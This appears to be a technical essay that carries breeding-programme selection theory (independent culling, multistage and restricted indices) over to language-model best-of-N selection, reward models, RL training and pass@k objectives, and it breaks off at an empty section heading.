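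Independent culling needs no weights. The breeder sets a cut-off for each trait and discards every animal that falls below any of them. Suppose two traits are uncorrelated, equally valued and perfectly measured, and the breeder keeps 10% of candidates. Selecting those with the highest sum of the two traits raises merit by 2.48 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of either trait. Keeping only candidates in the top 32% on both traits also selects 10%, but raises merit by 2.25 units. The gain is smaller because culling discards candidates that are outstanding on one trait and just below the cut-off on the other, and keeps candidates that barely clear both. Marulanda and colleagues calculated that, for wheat under the conventional scheme of two field trials, culling gave a yearly gain of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for the Smith–Hazel index.

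Culling one trait at a time still has its uses. The breeder doesn't have to measure the later traits on animals that failed the earlier ones. An index also assumes that a surplus of one trait can make up for a shortage of another, which is often false. A program that doesn't compile is worthless however readable it is, so a developer should simply filter it out.

### What the first cut does to the survivors

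Suppose a breeder keeps every candidate whose standardised score exceeds a cut-off x. If the scores are normal, the survivors' mean score is the selection intensity i, and the variance of their scores is 1 − k, where

k = i(i − x)

For the top 10%, x is 1.28 and i is 1.755, so k is 0.83 and the variance of the survivors' scores is only 17% of the original. Keeping the top half already removes most of the variance (k = 0.64), and keeping only the top 1% raises k to just 0.90.

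Other traits lose variance in proportion to their squared correlation with the score. If a trait Y correlates r with the score, then Y equals r times the score plus a remainder that is independent of it. The cut shrinks the variance of the first part from r² to r²(1 − k) and leaves the remainder alone, so Y keeps the fraction

1 − k · r²

of its variance. The same argument applies to covariances. If two standardised traits correlate c with each other, and r₁ and r₂ with the score, their covariance among the survivors is c − k · r₁ · r₂.

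Selection makes even uncorrelated traits correlated. If two uncorrelated traits each correlate 0.5 with the score, their correlation among the top 10% is −0.26. A survivor that is weak on one trait probably passed because it was strong on the other. A second stage that selects for one trait will therefore lower the average of the other, although the same selection in the original population would not have done so.

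### Reusing a score and adding a new one

A two-stage case shows how much these losses matter. Suppose answer quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a score has an accuracy of 0.71, so its error has the same variance as quality. The developer keeps the 10% of answers that score highest, then takes the best of eight survivors.

The first stage raises average quality by 0.71 × 1.755, or about 1.24. Among the eight survivors, the score's standard deviation is √0.17, or 0.41. If the developer ranks them on the same score, the best of the eight scores 1.42 × 0.41 = 0.58 above their mean. Each unit of score corresponds to 0.71 units of quality, so the second stage adds about 0.41. Without the first stage, the same best-of-eight step would have added 1.01.

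The developer could instead rank the survivors on a second score that is equally accurate but has independent errors. The two scores share only quality, so their correlation is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. Among the survivors, the second score has 1 − 0.83 × 0.25 = 79% of its original variance, giving a standard deviation of 0.89. Its covariance with quality falls from 0.71 to 0.41. The gain is 1.42 × 0.41 / 0.89, or about 0.66, which is 60% more than the gain from reusing the first score.

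These figures treat the survivors as normally distributed, which understates the gain from reusing the first score. The survivors' scores are concentrated just above the cut-off and have a long upper tail, so the best of eight is further above the average survivor than the formula predicts. Filtering and reranking on one score is roughly equivalent to taking the best of 80 candidates, which has a score 2.43 standard deviations above the mean and a quality of about 1.72. The first stage accounts for 1.24 of that, so reranking adds nearly 0.5, not 0.41. Survivors are close to normally distributed on the second score, so the gain of 0.66 from using it hardly changes. Reranking on the new score still adds more, but by about a third instead of 60%.

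Real scores often fall between these two cases. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons will share some errors. If the errors of the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the second stage adds about 0.52.

### Using both scores at the second stage

The developer in this example ignored the first score when ranking the survivors. The statistician William Cochran proposed a two-stage index that uses both scores, and Young extended it to any number of stages. In what Young called part and whole index selection, the first stage uses a partial index of the traits available at that point, and each later stage uses an index of every trait measured so far. For the two scores above, which are equally accurate, the best second-stage index is their sum. Selecting on that sum adds about 0.71, for a total of 1.95. Measuring both scores for all 80 candidates and choosing the highest sum would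 give about 1.98, so the breeder or developer can skip 72 of the 80 second measurements and lose very little.

Cochran also worked out the exact gain when both stages use cut-offs. If the fraction α of candidates passes both, the gain in quality is

(ρ₁ · z₁ · q₂ + ρ₂ · z₂ · q₁) / α

- ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the accuracies of the two scores in the original population.
- z₁ and z₂ are the heights of the normal curve at the two cut-offs.
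- q₂ is the probability that a candidate exactly at the first cut-off passes the second, and q₁ is the reverse.

With more stages, the probabilities become integrals over more dimensions, which were slow to compute and could fail to converge when the stages were highly correlated. Xu and Muir avoided these integrals by constraining each stage's index to be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Selection at the first stage then leaves the second index normally distributed with its variance unchanged, so a breeder can look up each stage's selection intensity in an ordinary table.

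The constraint discards information. In the example, the decorrelated index is the second score minus half the first. This subtraction removes the overlap due to the first score's errors, but it also removes some of the quality that both scores measure.

| Second-stage score | Accuracy among survivors | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| First score again | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Second score, decorrelated from the first | 0.53 | 0.58 |
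| Second score alone | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Sum of both scores | 0.66 | 0.71 |

A developer might accidentally decorrelate the two scores, for instance by regressing the reward model's score on the filter's score and reranking on the residual to isolate "new" information. In this example, reranking on the reward model's raw score would work better.

Börner and Reinsch (2012), in *Optimising multistage dairy cattle breeding schemes including genomic selection*, compared optimum and decorrelated indices in a model of a breeding programme with 100,000 Holstein cows. Candidates could face up to three stages of selection: pedigree information, a DNA test and a test on their daughters' milk. They report that when breeders used decorrelated indices with culling rates optimised for the optimum index, decorrelating reduced genetic gain by up to 40% in one path of selection, the choice of bulls to father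 the next bulls. The same mismatch reduced the whole programme's yearly gain by up to 29%. When each kind of index had culling rates optimised for it, the reduction from decorrelating was at most 5.5% and averaged 2%.

The bad advice was arguably a bigger problem than the lost gain. In one of Börner and Reinsch's scenarios, selection on pedigree had an accuracy of 0.54. Adding the DNA test raised this to 0.75 with an optimum index, but the decorrelated second-stage index reached only 0.53, slightly less than pedigree alone. A planner using decorrelated indices would therefore often drop a useful stage. For bulls that father cows, Börner and Reinsch examined 741 combinations of cost and accuracy in which the DNA test was at least moderately accurate. Two-stage selection was best in all of them under optimum indices, but under decorrelated indices a single stage appeared best in 680.

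Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Combined Multistage Linear Genomic Selection Indices To Predict the Net Genetic Merit*, found a larger loss in maize. They estimated that the optimum two-stage index achieved 97.5% of the response from measuring everything at once, while the decorrelated index achieved 90%. At the second stage, the optimum index had a correlation of 0.84 with merit, compared with 0.63 for the decorrelated index. Both papers recommend the optimum index, and Börner and Reinsch note that fast integration algorithms have removed the original reason for avoiding it.

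### Many rough tests or a few precise ones

Selecting in stages eases the trade-off between intensity and accuracy, because the breeder can test many candidates roughly and then test the best few carefully.

Gottardo, Gorjanc and colleagues (2018), in *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs*, simulated a case close to best-of-N. Surrogate sires are males that carry another male's sperm-producing stem cells, so a single donor could father a huge number of pigs, and the breeder needs to find the one best donor. A DNA test with an accuracy of 0.5 first screened the candidates, and the breeder could then test them using 14,000 offspring in total. The table shows the results of using all 14,000 in one round of tests, in years of progress beyond a conventional programme that uses the best 50 males.

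| Males tested | Offspring per male | Extra years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| 28 | 500 | 4.7 |
| 56 | 250 | 5.1 |
| 112 | 125 | 5.3 |
| 224 | 63 | 4.8 |
| 448 | 31 | 3.8 |

Splitting the same 14,000 offspring between two rounds could do better than the best single round. Testing 100 males on 60 offspring each, then the best 20 on 400 each, gave 6.5 years, even after subtracting the extra year that the second round takes. But testing 400 males on only five offspring each, then ten males on 1,200 each, gave 4.5 years, less than the best single round.

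The best scheme that Gottardo and colleagues found is at the edge of the range they tried, so a better split may exist outside it. They gave the first round at most 6,000 offspring and at least 100 males, and advanced at most 20 males to the second. The wheat scheme of Marulanda and colleagues is similar and comes from a finer search. Its first field trial tests 507 lines roughly, on five plots each, and its second tests the best 35 more precisely, on 60 plots each. The two trials therefore use similar numbers of plots, about 2,500 and 2,100.

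The same arithmetic applies to human ratings of a model's answers. Suppose a developer can collect 64 ratings for one important prompt, and a single rating has an accuracy of 0.71. Rating 64 answers once each and taking the best gives a gain of 1.65 standard deviations. Rating 32 answers twice gives 1.69, and rating 16 answers four times gives 1.58. If the developer rates 32 answers once, rates the best eight four more times each, and picks the one with the highest average across its five ratings, the gain is about 1.8.

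Selecting in stages also takes time, and the delay can determine whether a breeder should do it at all. In the model of Börner and Reinsch, a bull selected on pedigree and DNA is ready at 23 months, while waiting for his daughters' milk records delays his use until he is about five or six years old. The daughter test was worth the wait only when the DNA test had an accuracy below about 0.45. A reranker that adds a few seconds to each reply involves a similar tradeoff, except that delaying one reply doesn't delay the next, whereas waiting to select a bull delays the next generation.

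### Holding a trait still

The weights of a restricted index are the Smith–Hazel weights minus the multiple of P⁻¹G_Y that makes the expected change in one trait, Y, zero, where G_Y is the column of G for Y. Among all indices that leave Y unchanged on average, this one has the highest correlation with merit.

In the earlier example of X and Y, the restricted index weights the two traits about 2 to 1. X rises by 0.40 and Y does not change. If the breeder values both traits equally, the restriction reduces the total gain by less than 1%, because the Smith–Hazel index already left Y almost unchanged. If the breeder values only X, the restriction reduces the gain by 29%, since selection on X alone would have raised X by 0.56.

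Marulanda and colleagues calculated how much gain is lost by holding protein content constant in wheat, where high-yielding lines tend to have less protein. Without a restriction, protein content fell by 0.05 percentage points a year. Holding it constant cut the yearly gain in merit from 0.80 to 0.70. In their hypothetical cases with two equally valued traits, the loss depended heavily on the correlation. The Smith–Hazel index gained 13.5% more than the restricted index when the traits correlated −0.5, but 112.2% more when they correlated +0.5. With a positive correlation, the restriction blocks the improvement that one trait would have gained from selection on the other.

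A predetermined-gain index allows any target, such as raising one trait half as fast as another. Cerón-Rojas, Toledo and Crossa (2019), in *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory*, extend these indices to selection in stages by imposing the target at each stage. They advise against adding decorrelation, because this second constraint reduces the gain further. They also point out that independent culling cannot set such targets.

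For best-of-N, a restricted score is easy to build. Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 0.5 and its score correlates 0.3 with answer length. The score minus 0.3 times length, with both in standard deviations, is uncorrelated with length, so selecting on it leaves the average length unchanged. The accuracy of the new score depends on r, the correlation between length and real quality:

(0.5 − 0.3r) / √(1 − 0.3²)

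If length is unrelated to quality, accuracy rises to 0.52 because the correction removes a source of error. If r is 0.4, accuracy drops to 0.40 and the selector loses a fifth of its gain. A developer who wants to penalise length should therefore measure r first. The restriction also fixes only the average length, so individual answers can still be far too long.

### What the first stage should weigh

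If a designer knows what the second stage will measure, should the first stage concentrate on the same traits or on different ones?

Suppose an answer's merit is the sum of two unrelated parts of equal variance, correctness and clarity. The first stage estimates each part with an accuracy of 0.71 and passes the top 10% of answers. The second stage measures correctness exactly and selects the most correct of eight survivors. The table shows the gain in merit for different first-stage weights on correctness and clarity, assuming the survivors are normally distributed.

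| First-stage weights, correctness to clarity | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 2.33 |
| 1 to 1 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 2.69 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.57 | 1.21 | 2.78 |
| 0 to 1 | 1.24 | 1.42 | 2.66 |

Equal weights are best for the first stage alone, but the total is highest when clarity gets two to three times the weight of correctness, though only by about 3%. Filtering on both equally makes them negatively correlated among the answers that pass, so picking the most correct of these tends to give a less clear one. Filtering on correctness alone causes a larger loss, because neither stage then takes clarity into account.

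The answer changes if the second stage keeps the first-stage readings. A selector that combines the rough reading of clarity with its exact check of correctness, weighting each by how well it predicts merit, reaches a total of 2.92, and equal weights at the first stage are then optimal. More generally, if all the variables are jointly normal, every candidate has the same amount of uncertainty left after the first stage, so swapping a candidate for one with higher predicted merit can only improve the expected outcome. The first stage should then rank candidates by predicted merit, regardless of which trait the second stage checks.

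So a designer should weight the first stage towards whatever the second will miss, but only to the extent that the second stage discards information from the first. Language-model systems often discard this information because a filter passes on the surviving text without its score. Passing on the score may be easier than finding the right weighting, and in this example it produces a larger gain.

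A designer who can make only one first-stage measurement should choose the part that the second stage won't measure. In the example, measuring clarity gives a total of at least 2.66, compared with 2.33 for measuring correctness.

Su and Dekkers (2019), in *Modeling Multi-Stage Selection*, note that a harsh first cut loses few good candidates if the indices at the two stages are highly correlated, but may remove candidates that would have won later if the correlation is weak. A developer can check for such losses by letting a random sample of rejected answers through to the reranker and counting how often one of them wins.

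### From culling to model training

The formula for the index weights applies to selectors almost unchanged. The developer replaces Gw with the covariances between each easily obtained score and a trusted measure of quality, such as careful human ratings, calculated among answers to the same prompt. If quality isn't a linear function of the scores, a nonlinear prediction of quality will choose better answers than any linear index.

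The figures for lost variance depend on normal scores and a sharp cut-off. With other distributions, k can be quite different, but a developer can measure what fraction of the score's variance survives a filter. The rule that other traits lose variance in proportion to r² holds more generally, provided the trait has a straight-line relationship with the score and equal scatter around the line. Without equal scatter, the argument for ranking on predicted merit also fails. A best-of-eight step benefits from variable candidates, so passing an answer of uncertain quality can be more useful than passing one that is reliably a little better.

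Training can replace the first stage of selection, and the results then depend heavily on the form of training. A model that learned to imitate the top 10% of its own answers perfectly would have the same distribution as the answers that pass the first stage, so all the two-stage figures above would apply to it. The ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β reweights outputs without removing any. When the reward is normal with standard deviation σ, this reweighting raises the mean reward by σ²/β and leaves the variance unchanged. It can match the average score of the top 10% at a divergence of 1.54 nats from the original model, compared with 2.30 for the cut-off.

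In that ideal case, best-of-eight selection after training adds the full 1.01, whether the selector uses the training reward or a new score with independent errors. The new score's advantage in the two-stage example came entirely from the cut-off. After this kind of training, a new score is therefore better only when conditions depart from the ideal, for example when real training destroys variation or when reward errors grow among the highest-scoring outputs. The result also requires a reward with no ceiling, because with a pass-or-fail reward, little variation in reward remains when β is small.

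These calculations all assume the correlations are known, but selection makes them hard to estimate. In the two-stage example, a developer who records quality only for answers that passed the filter would find a correlation of 0.38 between the filter's score and quality. They might conclude that the score is nearly useless and replace it, even though the correlation among all answers is 0.71.

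## What ordinary training does to the variation a selector needs

One explanation for why reinforcement learning added so little to best-of-N in WebGPT is that training had removed the variation the selector needed. The standard objective does not necessarily cause this loss, and measurements of real models are mixed.

### Useful variation and its stand-ins

Variation is useful to a selector when outputs to the same prompt differ in quality. Researchers who report on "diversity" often measure something else.

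One such measure is token entropy. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gives token i probability p_i, the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy H of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain. It can be high even when the choice of token doesn't affect quality, as when "so" and "therefore" are equally likely. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive how rewards change entropy. Raising a token's score lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. With four candidate tokens at 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.39, so rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy and rewarding any other raises it. Entropy therefore collapses quickly when training keeps rewarding answers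 the model already favoured.

Variety of wording is another stand-in, and it too can mislead: ten versions of the same wrong argument may share few phrases.

Coverage is the probability p that a model assigns to correct answers for a given prompt, and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When answers are either right or wrong and the selector can identify the right ones, only p matters. For example, a model that always writes the same correct proof has perfect coverage despite having no variation.

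Models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in coverage. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves one and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@8 is 99.6%, while the second's is still 50%.

### What exact training does to the spread

If rewards are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, exact KL-penalised training raises the mean by σ²/β and leaves the variance alone, as noted earlier. The reason is that training multiplies the density by exp(r/β), and completing the square gives

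exp(−(r − μ)²/2σ²) · exp(r/β) ∝ exp(−(r − μ − σ²/β)²/2σ²)

This is the same bell curve in a new position, however small β is.

A cut-off that keeps the top 10% of answers, by contrast, leaves only 17% of the variance. If a selector that scores answers perfectly then picks the best of eight, that answer is about 2.4 standard deviations above the original mean. After KL-penalised training to the same mean, the best of eight is about 3.2 above. The original model produced answers at least that good only about once in 1,400 draws, so the comparison assumes that training can make very rare answers common.

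For other reward distributions, how the spread changes as β falls depends on skew. Let λ = 1/β, and let A(λ) be the logarithm of the average of exp(λr) over the reference's outputs. As Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, the slope of A is the trained policy's mean reward. The second derivative is the variance of that policy's reward, and the third is its third central moment, which is positive when the rewards have a long upper tail. So as β falls, the spread grows while there is a long upper tail and shrinks once rewards pile up under a ceiling. A normal distribution has no skew, so its spread doesn't change.

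A pass-or-fail reward can go through both phases. The table extends the earlier example of a model that answers correctly 10% of the time.

| Training | Pass@1 | Variance of reward | Pass@8 | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 0.1 the variation is gone, but only because almost every answer is correct. Training that reaches the exact solution can't lower pass@k for any k on the prompts it covers, as long as correct answers earn the highest reward. If a model does worse at 128 attempts after training, either training didn't reach the exact solution or the model was tested on prompts that training didn't cover.

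Exact training can still remove variation that a different selector would need. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) works out the case of a reward that falls with the squared distance from an ideal value. If that value is an answer length, training divides the variance of length by 1 + 2σ²/β, where σ is now the standard deviation of length before training. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, only a fifth of the variance remains. If the selector's ideal length differs from the training reward's, few answers will be near the selector's ideal.

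### How real training loses coverage

The exact solution adjusts to each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and it may not be able to identify which method a prompt needs.

Suppose method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves the other 40%. A model that picks between them at random on each attempt solves half the problems in one attempt and 99.6% within eight. If training can change only how often the model uses each method overall, the best policy for a single attempt is always to use A, which solves 60% of problems however many attempts the model makes.

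The KL penalty may not prevent this. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the exponential formula to whole strategies and shows that one strategy receives nearly all the probability once its advantage is large relative to β. Method A's advantage over B is 0.2, so at β = 0.01 its odds relative to B grow by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, when only below-average strategies can solve the hardest problems, any gain at one attempt becomes a loss at large enough k. The loss need not occur if a strategy that training favours can also solve those problems.

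Training can also miss rare correct answers because it samples only a few answers to each prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, draws a small group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. If a correct answer has probability 1%, a group of eight will not include it 92% of the time, and the prompt then provides no signal. Meanwhile, updates from other prompts can make the correct answer even rarer.

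Rewarding a token in one context tends to make it more probable in others, because a model represents different contexts in similar ways. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between the internal feature vectors of unrelated texts in the model Pythia-2.8B.

The network may also be unable to represent the exact solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case a very small β pushes training towards whatever high-scoring policies the network can reach, and these may produce only a few of the valid outputs. The argument doesn't provide an estimate of how much variation would be lost.

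### Measurements before and after training

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues at JetBrains (2025) used GRPO to train the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,490 problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks. They tested it on 276 other CodeContests problems and on a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench. They gave one version a reward equal to the fraction of tests its program passed, and rewarded another only when its program passed every test, which is also the criterion pass@k uses.

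| Training reward | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@128 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.211 | 0.541 | 0.211 | 0.510 |
| Fraction of tests passed | 0.257 | 0.516 | 0.268 | 0.493 |
| All tests or nothing | 0.092 | 0.227 | 0.117 | 0.230 |

With the fractional reward, pass@1 rose and pass@128 fell on both benchmarks. Because pass@k assumes a perfect selector, shared errors can't explain the fall, which points instead to lost coverage. But the drop on CodeContests is about seven problems, and Bagirov and colleagues give no error bars for it. The all-or-nothing reward lowered even pass@1, so that run did not trade coverage for accuracy.

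Longer training didn't lower max@128 further, here the highest fraction of tests passed among 128 programs. On CodeContests, it fell from 0.710 to 0.688 after one pass through the training data but was 0.696 after four. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 0.598 to 0.586 after one pass and was 0.609 after four, slightly above where it started.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, asks how often such losses are more than noise. A result counted as a crossover only if the trained model was significantly ahead of its original at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger number, on the same prompts. Of nine public models tested under the usual limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after correction for multiple tests. But some of these tests were weak, and one had only a 21% chance of detecting the estimated loss.

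The length limit can create or hide a crossover. Original models often write longer answers than trained ones, so a tight limit cuts off more of their attempts. On one set of 1,000 problems, the trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B never fell behind its original with a limit of 8,000 tokens but fell significantly behind with a limit of 32,000. Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems at the longer limit. The table shows each model's change from its original, in percentage points.

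| Model | One attempt | 128 attempts | Significant crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

On average, training improved results on hard problems. The losses came from 2–3% of the problems that the original model could sometimes solve, where the trained model settled on one wrong answer. For example, the original model behind ProRL solved each of two problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

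Yang also gives a formula for training that sharpens a model's existing preferences as well as rewarding correct answers. It explains how such training can raise success on one prompt and lower it on another of equal difficulty, depending on whether the wrong answers are scattered or concentrated. Suppose the correct answer to each of two prompts has probability 0.1. The remaining 0.9 belongs to a single wrong answer on the first prompt and is split evenly among 90 wrong answers on the second. If training squares every probability and multiplies the correct answer's weight by e², success falls to 8% on the first prompt and rises to 89% on the second.

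In a controlled experiment on 3,000 further problems, Yang trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model with four variants of GRPO. All four fell behind the original at around 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained only to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead throughout. By contrast, *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 7.2 points on mathematics, while pass@256 on the harder problems stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value. Length limits cut off 9.6% of the original model's answers and 1.6% of the trained model's, which may have slightly favored the trained model.

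These results suggest that ordinary training is a safe choice when the selector picks from a few attempts and can recognise a correct one. In the two significant crossovers on new problems, ordinary training began to do worse than no reinforcement learning at all somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. But an objective designed for several attempts can overtake ordinary training sooner, as one did between four and eight attempts in Ousherovitch and Tewari's experiment.

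There is less evidence for open-ended tasks. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO to follow instructions, using an existing reward model's score as the true measure of quality. The entropy of the first token fell steadily during training, and sampled answers became more alike in both meaning and style. The trained model's lead over the original in best-of-N reward narrowed as N grew. Training therefore achieved part of its gain by concentrating on answers that the original model could already produce, which a selector could have found anyway. But the study can't show how the two models would compare under a selector that makes mistakes.

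### Preparing a model for the next stage

Reinforcement learning needs variation too. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all succeed or all fail. If each of G answers succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Of the two models with equal pass@1 described earlier, the one that solves each problem half the time produces both correct and incorrect answers in nearly every group of eight, while the other never does. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning therefore has a reason to judge the preceding stage by more than its accuracy. That stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example solutions.

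Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether the choice of fine-tuning examples matters. They summarised the sequence of reasoning steps in each correct solution as a vector. From one pool, they selected a diverse set of solutions spread across these vectors and an equally large set of similar solutions from one dense region. They fine-tuned the same model on each set, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. The version trained on diverse solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 in puzzle environments not included in fine-tuning. Across all environments, it alone solved 1,133 questions, while the other version alone solved 53.

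These figures come from single runs. The similar set was also narrow by design, so the gap overstates what a developer would gain over an ordinary sample. On three public collections of solutions, diverse selection beat random selection and four other baselines by 1.2% to 10.8% of the mean score. The diverse set still led the similar one by 3.4 to 6.2 points on pass@8 when a single model, rather than several, wrote all the candidates.

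Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on diverse examples gives reinforcement learning more prompts with mixed results. Before that stage, the model trained on diverse examples was slightly less accurate on average than the one trained on similar examples, but it had mixed results on more prompts (54.7% versus 46.9%). They checked only 64 prompts, so the difference is five prompts. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the gain itself.

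Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, keep the examples and change when the model stops learning from them. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of a solution even when the model already produces it often, which takes probability away from others. They measure the harm with a coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability that π_D(y|x) / π(y|x) ≥ N

Here π_D is the distribution that the example solutions y come from, and π is the model. The profile gives the share of solutions that are at least N times as likely under π_D as under π, so lower is better. If a solution makes up 20% of the examples and 1% of the model's outputs, the ratio is 20. The solution then counts as missing at N = 16 but not at N = 32, which allows for more repeated sampling.

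TailSFT uses an offset rule. Training on a solution stops once

π(y|x) ≥ c · π₀(y|x)

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and c is a constant that the developer tunes. A simpler rule would stop at the same fixed probability for every solution. To see the difference, suppose a prompt has two correct solutions, with initial probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02. Removing all wrong answers would raise them to 0.8 and 0.2, ten times their initial values. With c = 10, the offset rule stops at exactly those levels. A fixed threshold would push both towards the same level, and ordinary fine-tuning on a sample that happened to contain only the first solution would drive the second towards zero.

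Malladi and colleagues prove that if the ideal policy is π₀ with its wrong answers removed, some value of c gives coverage at least as good as ordinary fine-tuning and the best fixed threshold, and it can be strictly better than both. Exact KL-penalised training on a pass-or-fail reward approaches the same ideal policy as β goes to zero. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find c, and it assumes that π₀ already ranks the correct solutions sensibly. The practical algorithm approximates the rule by skipping the solutions in each batch whose loss has fallen most since the start of training.

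They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 on four datasets and compared the two methods on 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. TailSFT had the higher pass@16 in 15 of them, while pass@1 rose in some and fell in others. After reinforcement learning, TailSFT had the higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In one coding comparison, its pass@1 was lower before reinforcement learning (51.4% against 53.0%) but higher afterwards (73.5% against 69.6%), so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the higher pass@1 before that stage would have ended up with the weaker model.

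TailSFT doesn't always help. On one dataset it lowered pass@16 by 2.7 points on the coding benchmark HumanEval+. A developer can check beforehand whether TailSFT is likely to help by running ordinary fine-tuning once and estimating how much coverage that run loses and gains on problems the original model solves sometimes but not always. In the 11 cases where the estimated loss was larger than the gain, TailSFT improved coverage on these problems in ten and made no real difference in the other.

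### When more spread does not help

These results support keeping good answers likely enough to be sampled, which is a narrower aim than general diversity. Even variation in quality can be useless if it falls in the wrong part of the score range. The table compares a policy whose answers always score 0.6 with two policies whose scores vary, assuming a perfect selector.

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Best of 8 |
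|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 or 0.2, equally often | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 usually, 0.8 one time in five | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The two varied policies have the same mean and standard deviation, but only the last benefits from selection. The other adds bad answers that the selector throws away, and does no better than the constant policy. Rare good answers don't help much either, because an excellent answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in fewer than 1% of sets of eight.

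A weak selector also gains less from variation among outputs. In the earlier comparison of policies A and B, the more variable B lost its advantage with eight draws once the accuracy of selection, ρ, fell to 0.5. Better selectors do gain more in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the gain in true reward from best-of-N grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

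The selector's accuracy may also change with the spread. If its errors have a fixed size, a wider range of quality makes the best answer easier to identify, and ρ rises. But if the extra variety consists of answers unlike those the selector learned from, its errors may grow and ρ may fall. A developer can find out by running the actual selector on both policies, with the number of draws planned for deployment, and having people judge the answers it picks.

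## Training for the best of several attempts

A developer who plans to keep the best of k answers can train for that directly by scoring each group of k answers by its best one, instead of scoring each answer separately. The mathematics is simplest when the selector never accepts a wrong answer as correct. A good set of tests for a program comes close to meeting this condition, but a reward model does not.

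### The pass@k objective

As before, p is the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training for k attempts means maximising the average of this over prompts. The chain rule gives the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters:

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

Ordinary training follows ∇p, so for a single prompt the new objective changes only the size of the step. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. Whether the remaining attempt succeeds matters only in that case.

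For k = 8, a prompt that the model solves half the time gets a weight of 8 × 0.5⁷, or 0.06. A prompt it solves 5% of the time gets 8 × 0.95⁷, or 5.6. The weight exceeds 1 for success rates below about 26%.

GRPO already gives hard prompts slightly more weight, because it divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this amounts to maximising 2 · arcsin(√p), which gives each prompt a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The 5% prompt then counts 2.3 times as much as the 50% prompt, compared with 89 times as much under pass@8.

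A large weight doesn't guarantee a large update, because ∇p also shrinks when success is rare. If training could adjust the log-odds of success on each prompt separately, the update would be proportional to k · p · (1 − p)^k. This is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), which is 50% for ordinary training (k = 1) and 11% for k = 8. Training for eight attempts therefore makes its largest updates on prompts that the model solves about one time in nine, and barely changes the model on prompts that it never solves.

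The developer doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from n sampled answers, of which c are correct. The standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 16 and k = 8, it comes to 0.77. Simply putting p = 2/16 into the formula for pass@k gives 0.66, which is too low on average. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k, so training for 64 attempts requires at least 64 samples per prompt.

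### Learning through "pick the best"

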